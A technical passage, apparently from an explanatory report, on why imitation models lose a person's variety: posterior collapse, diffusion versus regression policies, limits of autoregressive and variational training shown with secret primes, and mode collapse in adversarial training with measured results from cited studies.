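The imitator may also stop using z. If the decoder is a language model, it can often predict the answer well by itself, so passing information through z increases the KL from the prior and improves the decoder's score very little. Training can then settle on a recognition model that copies the prior and a decoder that ignores z. Researchers call this posterior collapse. It doesn't reduce fidelity if the decoder alone can match the person, but it reduces fidelity a lot when the decoder is simple.

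In the example of the driver who steers around the tree on either side, suppose z is "left" or "right", and the decoder is a bell curve whose centre and width can depend on z. If the imitator uses z, the decoder's average score is −0.73 nats and the KL from the prior is log 2, or 0.69, so the bound is −1.42. If it ignores z, the curve is centred on the tree and the bound is −2.53. The unweighted bound therefore favours keeping both routes. But developers often multiply the KL from the prior by a weight, β. In this example, when β is above about 2.6, the imitator that ignores z scores better.

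Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proved a general limit of this sort in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. Suppose the person uses K strategies equally often in the same situation. To reproduce the strategy in each recording, z must carry at least log K nats about it, so the KL from the prior must be at least log K. A collapsed imitator has zero KL and a total loss of L₀. The best imitator's loss is at most L₀, so its KL is at most L₀/β. If β is greater than L₀/log K, this KL is below log K, and the best imitator's z can't distinguish all K strategies.

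In their tests on simulated navigation, information about the strategy fell sharply as β rose, and the success rate fell towards zero. Every run above the limit, and several below it, failed to distinguish the strategies as accurately as they had required. They noted that ACT, a widely used variational method for training robots, sets β to 10 by default, and thought this probably produces imitators with a single strategy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that ACT always sets z to the average of the prior in use, so it would show little variety in any case.

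A small β causes a different problem, because it lets the recognition model place its hidden steps far from where the prior puts them. The decoder receives z from the recognition model during training but from the prior in use, so it may get values it was never trained on.

### Averaging several strategies into one

Most experiments on keeping a person's different strategies separate involve robots and video games, where an action is a set of continuous numbers. The simplest way to imitate such actions is regression, which outputs a single action and is trained to reduce its squared distance from the recorded one. This is maximum likelihood with a bell curve of fixed width, so the best-scoring output is the average of the person's actions. *Physical AI* gives the example of a cup that people pick up by the handle or the rim. The average of the two grasps may not hold the cup.

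Diffusion models avoid this by producing an action in many small steps. In training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action, and a network learns to predict the noise. To act, the imitator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A diffusion model is also a latent-variable model. Its latent variables are the partly noisy actions, and its recognition model is the fixed procedure that adds noise. Its usual loss is a reweighted variational bound.

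The network still predicts an average, but only over the recorded actions that could have led to the current noisy one. Once the driver's noisy position is clearly left of the tree, nearly all of those actions are on the left.

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, compared the two approaches on 566 recordings of people operating a simulated robot arm in a kitchen through virtual reality. Each recording shows four tasks, such as opening the microwave, and the dataset contains 25 different sequences of tasks in roughly equal numbers. The researchers measured how often an imitator completed four tasks. They also measured how far its choice of task sequences, and the situations it reached, were from the people's. For this they used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution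 into another. These are the results for the largest networks:

| | Completed four tasks | Distance in task sequences | Distance in situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 69% | 1.47 | 0.397 |
| Diffusion | 77% | 1.35 | 0.340 |
| Diffusion with extra noise-removal steps | 88% | 1.17 | 0.365 |
| Diffusion, likeliest of several samples | 89% | 1.31 | 0.418 |
| Sample of the human recordings | 98% | | 0.223 |

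Plain diffusion was better than regression, though for task sequences the difference was within the margin of error. With a smaller network the gap was clear, at 1.31 against 1.91. Choosing the likeliest of several samples completed the most tasks but led to situations less like those people encountered, much as cautious sampling makes generated text less like human writing.

Pearce and colleagues also tried guidance, a technique that image generators use to follow a prompt more closely. People started with the bottom burner 10% of the time. The imitator did so 7% of the time without guidance and 25% of the time with strong guidance. Strong guidance also cut its completion rate from 63% to 8%.

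In a second experiment, Pearce and colleagues used 45,000 moments of play by one skilled player of the shooting game Counter-Strike. The player scored 36.5, the best diffusion imitator 24.0 and the best regression imitator 17.8. Over two-second stretches of play, the distance from the human's actions was 44.4 for diffusion and 48.9 for regression, compared with 0.38 for the human's own play, so diffusion closed only a small part of this gap. They noted that their method learns the distribution of actions at one moment, but not how choices at different moments depend on each other.

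Later work helps explain why regression did so well in the kitchen. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct strategies robot datasets contain for the same situation. Their estimates were 1.14 to 1.23 for the kitchen recordings, depending on how far ahead they looked, and 1.00 to 1.16 for four other standard simulated datasets. In most situations, people's recorded actions followed a single strategy, so regression had no conflicting strategies to average. The researchers then recorded a task in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two clearly different ways. Regression averaged them and never succeeded. One variational imitator succeeded 85% of the time but learned only one way of grasping, so a high success rate doesn't show that an imitator has kept the human's variety.

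*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that a standard diffusion imitator can also suppress or drop strategies during training, even when each strategy appears equally often in the recordings.

It can also produce actions between two strategies. Many samplers use a smooth function to turn a random number u into an action. In the driver's case, the position has to cross from the left of the tree to the right at some value of u. If u is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the position changes by at most L metres per unit of u, at least about 0.8/L of the outputs land within a metre of the tree's centre. This minimum is 8% for L = 10, and reducing it to 0.1% requires L = 800.

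Datres and colleagues proved a related limit on how many well-separated strategies a smooth sampler can produce, and tested it on four navigation tasks. In the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, the sampler switched sharply between routes and succeeded at least 99% of the time. In the two tasks with 16 routes, it covered nearly all the routes, but about half of the in-between random numbers gave invalid paths, and it succeeded 47% and 41% of the time. Common ways of stabilizing training make the sampler smoother, so they can worsen this problem.

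### The secret primes

Even if an imitator has a hidden step that represents exactly what the person did, it can be impossible to train with the variational bound. Suppose a person uses a computer to pick two random 300-digit primes, multiplies them and writes down only the product, padded to 600 digits. A program can do the same in moments. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁹⁷ such primes, so each product has a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵⁹⁴, and a perfect imitator has a log-likelihood of −1,367.6 nats.

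However, checking that a particular number has this probability requires knowing that it is the product of two such primes. No publicly known method can factor a number this large in a practical amount of time.

Let z be the pair of primes. Suppose the imitator writes the correct product 99% of the time and 600 random digits otherwise. The recognition model is given the product and must output the primes. If it can't factor, almost every pair it outputs is wrong, and given a wrong pair, the imitator would write the person's number only if its random digits happened to match. The recognition model then does best by matching the prior.

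| | True score | Bound | Outputs that are real products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks primes, slips 1% of the time | −1,367.6 | −1,386.2 | 99% |
| Writes 600 random digits | −1,381.6 | −1,381.6 | about 1 in 1.2 million |

The bound is higher for the worse of the two imitators. Training can raise the bound by making slips more frequent, and in this example it is highest for the imitator that slips every time. Even the true scores of the two imitators differ by only 14 nats, or 1%.

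### Reversible algorithms

Taylor and colleagues were referring to this limitation when they wrote that variational autoencoders can efficiently imitate a human only by "reversible" algorithms. They cite *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013), which studies how to run a random process backwards. In one example, the light falling on a surface and the share it reflects determine its brightness, which an observer measures with some error. To run this backwards, a program starts from the measurement, samples a plausible true brightness, and then samples a combination of light and surface that would produce it. Each backward step is a small prediction problem that the program can learn to solve from examples.

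A process is reversible in this sense if, at every step, one can efficiently sample the inputs that probably led to a given output. The steps don't need unique inverses. For example, many combinations of light and surface give the same brightness, and the program only has to produce them with the right probabilities.

One method that Stuhlmüller and colleagues used to generate training examples stopped working on steps whose output is almost fixed by their input, so they trained on a looser version of the process and gradually tightened it. Multiplication is an extreme case, because the inputs completely determine the output. The developer can multiply primes to generate as many training pairs of primes and products as they like for the recognition model, but there is no known way to learn factoring from them.

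The limitation applies to the imitator's algorithm, and a different algorithm may produce the same behaviour. If a person shuffles a pack of cards by a complicated procedure that leaves every order equally likely, an imitator can ignore the procedure and pick an order at random. The bound is an obstacle only when every efficient way of producing the behaviour is hard to reverse.

### What token-by-token models cannot represent

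An ordinary language model has no hidden step and needs no recognition model, but it faces a similar obstacle. *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of writing down a pair of secret primes. In the order p, q, pq, each token is easy to produce, because the model can multiply the primes it has already written. In the order pq, p, q, the model has only the product to work from when it writes p, because any primes it used to produce the product were not kept.

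A model that could do this faithfully could factor any such product if it were given the product as the start of its answer and left to continue. The post also rules out a good approximation. If the model can factor a randomly chosen product with average probability ε, the overlap between its distribution and the person's is less than √ε, even if it outputs only products that are easy to factor. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for those with no outputs in common. If ε is one in a million, the overlap is below 0.1%.

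Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a result of this kind for all compact autoregressive models. Autoregressive models produce one token at a time from the tokens before it, and compact ones have a number of parameters and a computing time per token that grow no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The paper's example is a text that contains a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make the formula true. A finished text is quick to check. But to give the first variable's value the right probability, the model has to know whether any solution starts with that value, and finding this out is as hard as solving the formula.

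Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no compact autoregressive model can give positive probability to all the valid texts and no others, or even estimate the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. More data and longer training don't help, because no suitable parameters exist.

The theorem concerns long texts in the worst case. In Lin and colleagues' construction, the probability of a text falls exponentially with its length, so the long texts on which the model fails make up a tiny share of the distribution. An imitator could fail on all of them and still have a very small divergence from the source. The primes example is stronger in this respect because the model fails on nearly everything the person writes.

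Lin and colleagues also describe the trade-offs that let other types of model avoid the limit. An energy-based model learns to score whole texts, and its scores need not add up to 1 across all texts.

| Type of model | Compact | Scores a text quickly | Samples a text quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no |
| Autoregressive with hidden tokens | yes | no | yes |
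| Lookup table | no | yes | yes |

Hidden tokens add this power only if the model writes them before the visible text. If it writes them afterwards, an ordinary autoregressive model can produce the same visible text without them.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) also uses factoring as an example, but its main theorem is more encouraging. Suppose a test can tell the imitator's next k tokens from the source's after the same opening text. Making outputs that fail the test less probable would then improve the imitator's likelihood. If training has found the best network of its size, and a slightly larger one would hardly do better, no such test of limited size can exist, so maximum likelihood has removed every difference that a discriminator of limited size could have found.

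The theorem is consistent with the primes example because it lets the network's computing time grow exponentially with k, which would be enough to factor any number that fits into k tokens. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which gradient methods don't guarantee.

### Training a model that can only produce samples

Adversarial training doesn't need the probability of an answer at all. The discriminator sees finished answers, and any program that can produce them can take part in the game. An imitator that picks two primes and multiplies them gets the best possible score, since its products have the same distribution as the person's. Policy-gradient training also works with hidden steps:

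∇ E_q[R(x, y)] = E_q[R(x, y) · (∇ log q(z|x) + ∇ log q(y|x, z))]

The average is over the imitator's own samples of z and y. The program picks z itself, so it never has to infer z from the answer. This is why Taylor and colleagues wrote that adversarial models can, in principle, use any algorithm to imitate the human.

The advantage depends on having hidden steps. A language model that writes only visible tokens cannot list a product before its factors, whether it is trained adversarially or by maximum likelihood. Training also has to find the right algorithm, and the reward helps with this only if the discriminator can recognize a real product. The discriminator can do so easily when the person reveals the primes afterwards, because it can multiply them. A developer who gives up computable probabilities also can no longer use held-out likelihood to check the result.

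### Recording the person's working

Taylor and colleagues asked whether adding suitable information could make an irreversible task reversible. It can in the primes example. If the person's record contains the two primes followed by their product, maximum likelihood can train on the whole record without a recognition model. When the imitator is used, it writes the primes where the reader can't see them and shows only the product.

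Theory and experiment both support recording intermediate steps. Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even very simple next-token predictors can approximate any efficiently computable function if they train on texts that include the steps. *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*, from the University of Chicago, reports that ordinary fine-tuning reached less than 1% accuracy on multiplication, while a method that includes the intermediate steps at first and gradually removes them reached 100%.

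For imitation, the difficulty is finding out how the person reached their answer. Most human text doesn't show the steps, and people can't report steps they aren't aware of. Asking someone to think aloud may also change what they write. An explanation the person gives afterwards may not describe what happened, and it is useful only if the developer moves it in front of the answer.

A developer can instead let the imitator generate the missing thoughts. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) does this by treating a language model's reasoning as the latent variable. The imitator writes its reasoning before it sees the person's reply. This can work if it often enough produces a thought that makes the reply likely, but for the secret primes it would almost never guess the right pair.

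Few people publish products of secret primes, but many ordinary tasks have the same structure. *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* lists several in which a person settles something in private and reveals it later or not at all:

- In Twenty Questions, the person chooses an object at the start, but an imitator without hidden steps has to work out for each answer which objects still fit.
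- A puzzle-setter starts from a completed Sudoku grid and removes digits.
- A teacher chooses the roots 3 and −7 and writes the exercise x² + 4x − 21.
- A mystery writer knows who did it before placing the clues.

These tasks vary widely in how hard they are to reverse. After "x² + 4x", a small search finds the constants that give whole-number roots. In an ordinary game of Twenty Questions, an imitator could run through a list of a thousand objects. The post makes the game intractable only by allowing questions about an object's hash, a string of digits computed by scrambling the object's name. A Sudoku is harder, since every digit the imitator writes must leave a grid with exactly one solution. Long mysteries are probably also hard in practice, because many small clues have to agree with a culprit the text hasn't yet named.

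The same difficulty affects writing that people plan or revise out of order, such as an introduction written last. The imitator has to write the text from start to finish, even though the opening depends on decisions the person made about the end. A hidden draft would make this much easier, but the published text doesn't contain one, so training by likelihood has to infer it.

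## Adversarial training and mode collapse

Adversarial training scores only finished outputs, so it doesn't have to infer a hidden draft. But it replaces a fixed objective with a game between two models, and the game can fail in ways that likelihood training can't. The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the imitator produces only a few of the kinds of output that the person produces.

### The training loop

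After the usual supervised fine-tuning, adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. The imitator answers a batch of questions that the person also answered.
2. The discriminator trains on both sets of answers, so that it scores the person's higher and the imitator's lower.
3. The updated discriminator scores the imitator's answers, and the training program turns these scores into rewards.
4. The imitator trains to make the high-reward answers more likely.

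Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, describe typical settings for a language model that copies another language model. The imitator writes eight answers to each question. The discriminator gives each answer a score r, which can be any number. If y is the recorded answer and ỹ is the imitator's, the discriminator's loss for the pair is

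log(1 + exp(r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y)))

This loss is small when the recorded answer scores well above the imitator's. After subtracting the group's mean score, the program divides by the group's standard deviation. The earlier example's scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 then become rewards of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores a tenth as far apart would give the same rewards, so the updates stay large even when the discriminator hardly distinguishes between the answers.

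### Imitating sequences of actions

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this loop to behaviour that unfolds over time. In their method, GAIL, the imitator acts in a simulated environment, and each situation is recorded with the action taken in it. The discriminator learns to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the imitator to get better scores from the discriminator over the rest of the run, while limiting how much each update can change it. An action that looks normal but leads to unfamiliar situations therefore lowers the imitator's later scores, which counteracts the build-up of errors that affects behavioural cloning.

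The demonstrators in the tests were controllers trained by reinforcement learning, not people. Each demonstration contained about 50 situation–action pairs. The table gives the average score on several simulated tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| One-legged hopping | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
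| Two-legged running | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid walking | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reaching for a target | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations on most tasks, but on the reaching task with four demonstrations it did worse than random movement, which scored −43.2. It also took 25 million practice steps (500 rounds of 50,000) to learn hopping from about 200 recorded steps. Practice on this scale is feasible in a simulator, or when a model writes text by itself, but not with real patients or conversation partners.

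These scores measure success at the task, so they can hide differences in behaviour. In hopping with four demonstrations, the imitator matched the demonstrator's average score, but its scores had a standard deviation of only 7, compared with 184 for the demonstrator. In running, the imitator's scores varied more than the demonstrator's, so the method doesn't always reduce variation.

### Inferring a reward function

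GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. A common version assumes that the person produces each output with probability

p̂(y) = exp(R(y)) / Z

where R is the unknown reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finn and colleagues proved that one form of adversarial training does exactly the same thing. In this form, the discriminator outputs p̂(y) / (p̂(y) + q(y)). The program calculates q(y) from the imitator, as it can for a language model, so the discriminator only has to learn R and Z. Training the discriminator then fits p̂ to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, and training the imitator minimizes the reverse KL from p̂.

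The best R here is log p(y) plus a constant regardless of the imitator, whereas an ordinary discriminator has to change whenever the imitator does. Finn and colleagues thought a fixed optimum might make training considerably more stable.

The inferred reward reflects how often the person does something, which may differ from how much they value it. If a person says yes 80% of the time, the reward for yes exceeds the reward for no by log 4, or about 1.39. Maximizing this reward alone would make the imitator always say yes, but the entropy term in the reverse KL makes 80% the best rate. A careless slip and a deliberate choice get the same reward if the person makes each 5% of the time.

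Ho and Ermon also explain why an imitator should not match the demonstrations exactly. A few demonstrations leave out almost every situation in a large environment, and an exact match would require the imitator to avoid all the situations left out. A discriminator of limited capacity helps because it can treat similar situations alike, but the same limit can prevent it from detecting that the imitator has stopped doing something that people do in the demonstrations.

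### How collapse happens

Suppose a person answers a question with A half the time and B the other half, and the imitator answers A 60% of the time. A perfect discriminator would give a probability of 0.45 that an A came from the person, and 0.56 for a B. If that discriminator stayed fixed, the imitator would do best by always answering B. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that every ordinary update is a partial collapse toward whatever the current discriminator rates as most human.

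If the imitator moves all the way to B before the discriminator catches up, the next perfect discriminator outputs 0.33 for B and 1 for A. The imitator then moves to A, and the cycle can go on indefinitely. The imitator gives both answers equally often when averaged over training, but only one of them at any given time. Smaller steps by the imitator, or a discriminator that adapts faster, can let the two settle, with the imitator giving each answer half the time. Metz and colleagues compare the cycle to matching pennies, a game in which players who keep adjusting to each other by fixed steps never settle.

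With policy-gradient training, the imitator can also get stuck at B because it never samples A. All eight of its answers then get the same score, so subtracting the mean leaves each with a reward of zero.

Missing variety is hard to detect when the discriminator scores one output at a time. Suppose a person mentions the weather in 10% of their letters, and the imitator never does but is otherwise perfect. The person could have written any of the imitator's letters. The imitator's letters differ only in that those that don't mention the weather are slightly too common, so a perfect discriminator would give each one a 0.474 probability of being the person's, instead of 0.5. An imperfect discriminator could easily miss such a small difference.

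*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) cites a theoretical result that, for a discriminator of size n, an imitator can bring the game within ε of its best possible value while producing only about (n log n)/ε² different outputs. These outputs need not be copies of the training data.

### Early evidence from image generators

Metz and colleagues showed the cycle on a small artificial problem whose data formed eight clusters arranged in a ring. An ordinary adversarial generator moved around the ring from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time.

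The generator was then trained with lookahead. Before each generator update, the program simulates several training steps of the discriminator and calculates how a change in the generator would affect them. The generator now gains less by moving all its output to one cluster, because the simulated discriminator responds by lowering that cluster's score. With ten simulated steps, the generator quickly spread its output over all eight clusters.

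In a second test, each picture combined three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. Metz and colleagues sampled 25,600 pictures from each trained generator and counted how many combinations appeared at least once.

| Discriminator's size relative to generator | No look-ahead | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

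Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than ten steps of look-ahead. The models in this test were deliberately small, and ordinary-sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without look-ahead. The computation per update also grows in proportion to the number of look-ahead steps.

Looking at a handful of samples can miss mode collapse. Metz and colleagues trained generators with 0, 1, 5 and 10 steps of look-ahead on small photographs and saw no obvious difference in quality. They then searched for the closest picture each generator could make to each of 1,280 training photographs. The generator without look-ahead had the best match for 0.6% of the photographs, and the one with 10 steps had the best match for 61%.

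### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang developed a way to estimate how many different outputs a generator has. In a group of just 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday. In the same way, a sample will usually contain a repeat long before it includes every possible output. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw M outputs from the generator.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
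3. Have a person check whether any pair is a duplicate.
4. Repeat with new samples to estimate γ, the probability that a sample of M outputs contains a duplicate.

The effective number of outputs, N, is then limited by

N ≤ 2M / (√(9 + (24/M) · log(1/(1 − γ))) − 3)

This is close to M² / (2 log(1/(1 − γ))) when M is large. N is the number of equally likely outputs for which two random draws would match as often as two of the generator's outputs do.

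When a standard generator was trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, samples of around 400 of its faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. The formula gives a limit of about 116,000 distinct faces, and the rougher estimate that Arora and Zhang used, M², gives 160,000, both below the size of the training set. The duplicated faces differed from the closest training photographs the researchers could find, so the generator had not simply memorized its data. Another adversarial method needed samples of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which implies up to about a million distinct faces by the rougher estimate.

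The number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory suggested it might. The test was rough and varied only one aspect of the discriminator. A generator of small pictures of everyday objects did worse on some categories. Samples of only 50 cars or 50 frogs usually contained a duplicate, which implies an effective total of about 1,800 distinct pictures for each category, compared with 6,000 real ones.

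N can be small even if a generator has many rare outputs. If one face makes up 10% of its output, a sample of 20 will usually contain a repeat, however varied the other faces are. Arora and Zhang count this as a failure too. For imitation, the right comparison is between how often the model repeats itself and how often the person does. Arora and Zhang could not compare adversarial training with variational training, because the variational model's faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

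### What generators leave out

Counting duplicates doesn't reveal what a GAN fails to generate. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network that labels each pixel in a picture as one of 336 kinds of object, such as bed, curtain or person. They summarized how 10,000 generated pictures differed from 10,000 real ones in how much of each object appeared and how these amounts varied together.

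| Bedroom generator | Distance from real pictures |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |

Even StyleGAN, the best of the three, produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. The generators differ in both architecture and training, so we can't tell from the table what caused the improvement.

Bau and colleagues also tried to make the generators reproduce particular photographs. To make the search manageable, they searched directly over activations in the middle of the network. If the later layers can't produce a picture from any such activations, the whole generator can't produce it either. Reconstructions of church photographs left out large human figures and fences instead of drawing them badly.

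This pattern may arise because a badly drawn person lets the discriminator identify a picture as generated, while a church with nobody in front of it looks like an ordinary photograph. A model imitating a writer could similarly leave out the kinds of joke it tells badly, and each of its texts would still look like the writer's.

### The same generator trained both ways

Most comparisons of adversarial and likelihood training also change the model, so they can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, avoided this problem by training the same generator both ways. The generator turns random numbers into a picture through reversible steps, so one can calculate the exact probability density of any picture. *Flow-GAN* (2017) combines likelihood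 and adversarial training.

Danihelka and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN for the adversarial version. Its discriminator, called a critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. Unlike Jensen–Shannon divergence, this distance shrinks steadily as two distributions with no overlap move closer.

On small pictures of faces, the likelihood-trained generator needed 4.27 bits per colour value to encode pictures held out from training. Giving every possible picture the same density would need 8 bits. The adversarially trained generator needed more than 8 bits, although its faces looked more coherent. It gave low densities to all 19,867 held-out pictures, so a few unusual photographs don't explain the result. Danihelka and colleagues also found nearly infinite losses with the original Jensen–Shannon objective.

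They also ran the generator backwards to find which random numbers would have produced the held-out faces. The generator normally draws these numbers with a standard deviation of 1. For the likelihood-trained version, the first two recovered numbers had standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.03. For the adversarial version, the standard deviations were 3.95 and 8.96, so many real faces corresponded to random numbers that the generator would almost never draw.

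The difference in likelihood therefore comes from the objective, but the pictures look less different than its size suggests. The adversarial generator concentrated its probability in a region with almost no volume, partly by making neighbouring pixels too strongly correlated. A real face just outside that region gets an extremely low density even if a nearly identical face lies inside it. Mode collapse would also produce a poor likelihood, so we can't tell from the likelihood alone how many kinds of face were missing.

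### Discriminators that compare several outputs

One remedy for mode collapse is to show the discriminator a batch of outputs at once. Suppose a person says yes 80% of the time and the imitator always does. The best possible discriminator identifies the source correctly 60% of the time from one answer. It is right 95% of the time from ten independent answers to the same question, because the person would say yes in all ten only 11% of the time.

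Danihelka and colleagues designed a critic that uses this kind of information, to help it keep up with changes in the generator without retraining as often. A network summarizes a batch of the generator's latest pictures, and the critic uses the summary when it scores each picture. Metz and colleagues list minibatch discrimination, an earlier technique, among the tricks then in use, but add that training still worked only for a narrow range of settings.

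Imitating a person in this way is harder, because a batch of ten imitator answers to one question must be compared with ten human answers to the same question, and records usually contain only one. A discriminator can still compare batches of answers to different questions, but it then has to learn how much of the variety comes from the questions.

### Changing the loss and the reward

A discriminator may also fail to distinguish the imitator's answers from each other. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, traced this to the pairwise loss. Suppose the recorded answer scores 2. If two imitator answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.13, but if they score 1 and −1, it is 0.18. For a given average score, the loss is lowest when all the imitator's answers score the same. Dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation then turns noise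 into large rewards.

In one training run, the discriminator's scores for about 8.5% of groups of answers had a standard deviation less than 15% of the overall standard deviation. Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's scores toward the spacing of a bell curve. They also applied a formula that widens the larger gaps between scores before computing rewards. The share of such groups fell below 2%, and all that remained consisted of eight identical answers, which no scoring method could separate. On held-out chat questions, a 3-billion-parameter imitator's score from a judge model rose from 48.4 to 50.2.

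This remedy could harm fidelity. When the imitator matches the person exactly, all its answers should get the same score and training should not change it, but the added term still pushes the scores apart. If the discriminator repeatedly scores one style higher for no good reason, the imitator will drift toward that style and away from the person.

Another approach is to change how the discriminator's estimate becomes a reward. The formula that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search is

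R(u) = ½ · (tanh u + 1) / (1 + exp(−u)), where u = log(p/q)

GAIL's reward is log(1 + exp(u)). At u = −2, which was typical of nearly random play, GAIL gives 18% of the reward it gives for behaviour that the demonstrator and imitator show equally often. The new formula gives less than 1%. On the game used for the search, the Wasserstein distance between the imitator's behaviour and the demonstrator's was 20% smaller with the new formula than with GAIL. Chirra and colleagues also tried five ways of stabilizing the discriminator on a set of simple games, and the new formula did better than GAIL with three of them.

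The new reward can't exceed 1, which is four times the reward for perfectly matched behaviour. GAIL's reward has no upper limit, so it gives the imitator a stronger incentive to bring back behaviour it has almost dropped. In the running task, the new reward also made the imitator's choice of actions less varied. That may have suited these tests, because the demonstrators were trained by reinforcement learning, but it could be a disadvantage when imitating a less consistent human.

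### Keeping earlier outputs

A discriminator that trains only on the imitator's latest answers can lose its ability to detect mistakes the imitator has stopped making. If those mistakes return, the discriminator has to learn to detect them again. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each containing a question, the recorded answer and an earlier imitator answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The imitator still trains only on its latest answers, so its training remains on-policy.

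Keeping old samples was already common in robotics when Finn and colleagues wrote in 2016, because producing new ones takes a lot of resources. Ma and colleagues keep earlier answers to steady the reward. They prove that the discriminator's best score for an answer is log(p/q) plus a constant that depends only on the question, where p is the distribution of human answers and q is the distribution of all the non-human answers the discriminator trains on. Adding earlier answers changes q and therefore the reward.

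In their example, answers are of two kinds, A and B. The model being copied gives A 80% of the time, and the imitator currently gives it 20% of the time. With only the latest answers, the gap between the scores of A and B is

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 = 2.77

Suppose the pool contains A and B equally often. A batch drawn half from the pool and half from the latest answers is then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap becomes

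log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 = 2.01

The discriminator still prefers A, but less strongly, so a temporary swing in the imitator causes a smaller swing in the reward.

The pool can also hide a current error. In the earlier example of a person who says A and B equally often, suppose the imitator now produces only B and the pool contains only A. The mixture matches the person perfectly, so even the best discriminator gives the imitator no signal to correct the error. This can't last long, because the pool covers only about 16 updates. Ma and colleagues' proof that the pool makes the reward more accurate assumes that the pool reduces random error by more than it adds bias.

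They tested the method by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to copy GPT-5 Chat, using about 192,000 of its answers. Three judge models rated the results on four sets of questions. The pool improved the rating in all 24 comparisons with the version that used only the latest answers, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. The comparisons are not independent, because they share questions and answers.

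In one run of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues also recorded how often the discriminator scored GPT-5's answer above the imitator's latest one. This accuracy fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it. It averaged about 89% without the pool and 90% with it, so for most of training the discriminator could still easily tell both imitators from GPT-5.

The ratings don't measure whether the pool prevents mode collapse. In the evaluation, each imitator gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely token, so an imitator that had lost all its variety could have received the same rating.

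## Differences a discriminator fails to detect

If adversarial training fully succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than chance at distinguishing the imitator from the person. The imitator then matches the person in every way this discriminator can detect, but may differ in other ways. A better discriminator reduces these differences, although any discriminator that sees only outputs would miss some.

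### Grammar without content

Taylor and colleagues imagine the simplest case, a discriminator that can assess grammar but not content. It treats all grammatical answers alike, so it can learn only how often the person and the imitator write grammatically. If both always write grammatically, it scores every answer 0.5.

Suppose a person asked to name the capital of Australia says Canberra 95% of the time and Sydney 5% of the time, and the imitator reverses these rates. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is 0.49 nats, out of a possible 0.69, yet the imitator gets a perfect result against this discriminator. Maximum likelihood would give the imitator a loss of 2.85 nats per answer, compared with 0.20 for a perfect imitator. Calculating that loss requires no knowledge of geography beyond the person's answers.

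The imitator has usually had supervised fine-tuning, so its outputs already contain some correct content. A discriminator that checks only grammar does nothing to preserve that content during later updates. Training a more capable discriminator solves this problem, but a fixed judge model with the same weakness can't improve, so an imitator can keep exploiting it.

### A limited number of parameters

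A discriminator that understands content still has a finite size. The birthday test in the previous section grew out of a theorem by Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. They measure how far apart two distributions look to a class of discriminators by the largest gap in average score that any of them can produce:

d(p, q) = max over D of |E_p[D(x, y)] − E_q[D(x, y)]|

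If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the largest gap is 0.1, the best discriminator in the class identifies the source of an answer correctly 55% of the time. Arora and colleagues proved that an imitator can keep the gap below ε by reciting answers from a fixed list. For discriminators with n parameters, a list of this length is enough:

m = c · n · log(L · n/ε) / ε²

Here c is a constant, and L limits how sharply the score can change with the parameters. The list is a random sample of the person's answers.

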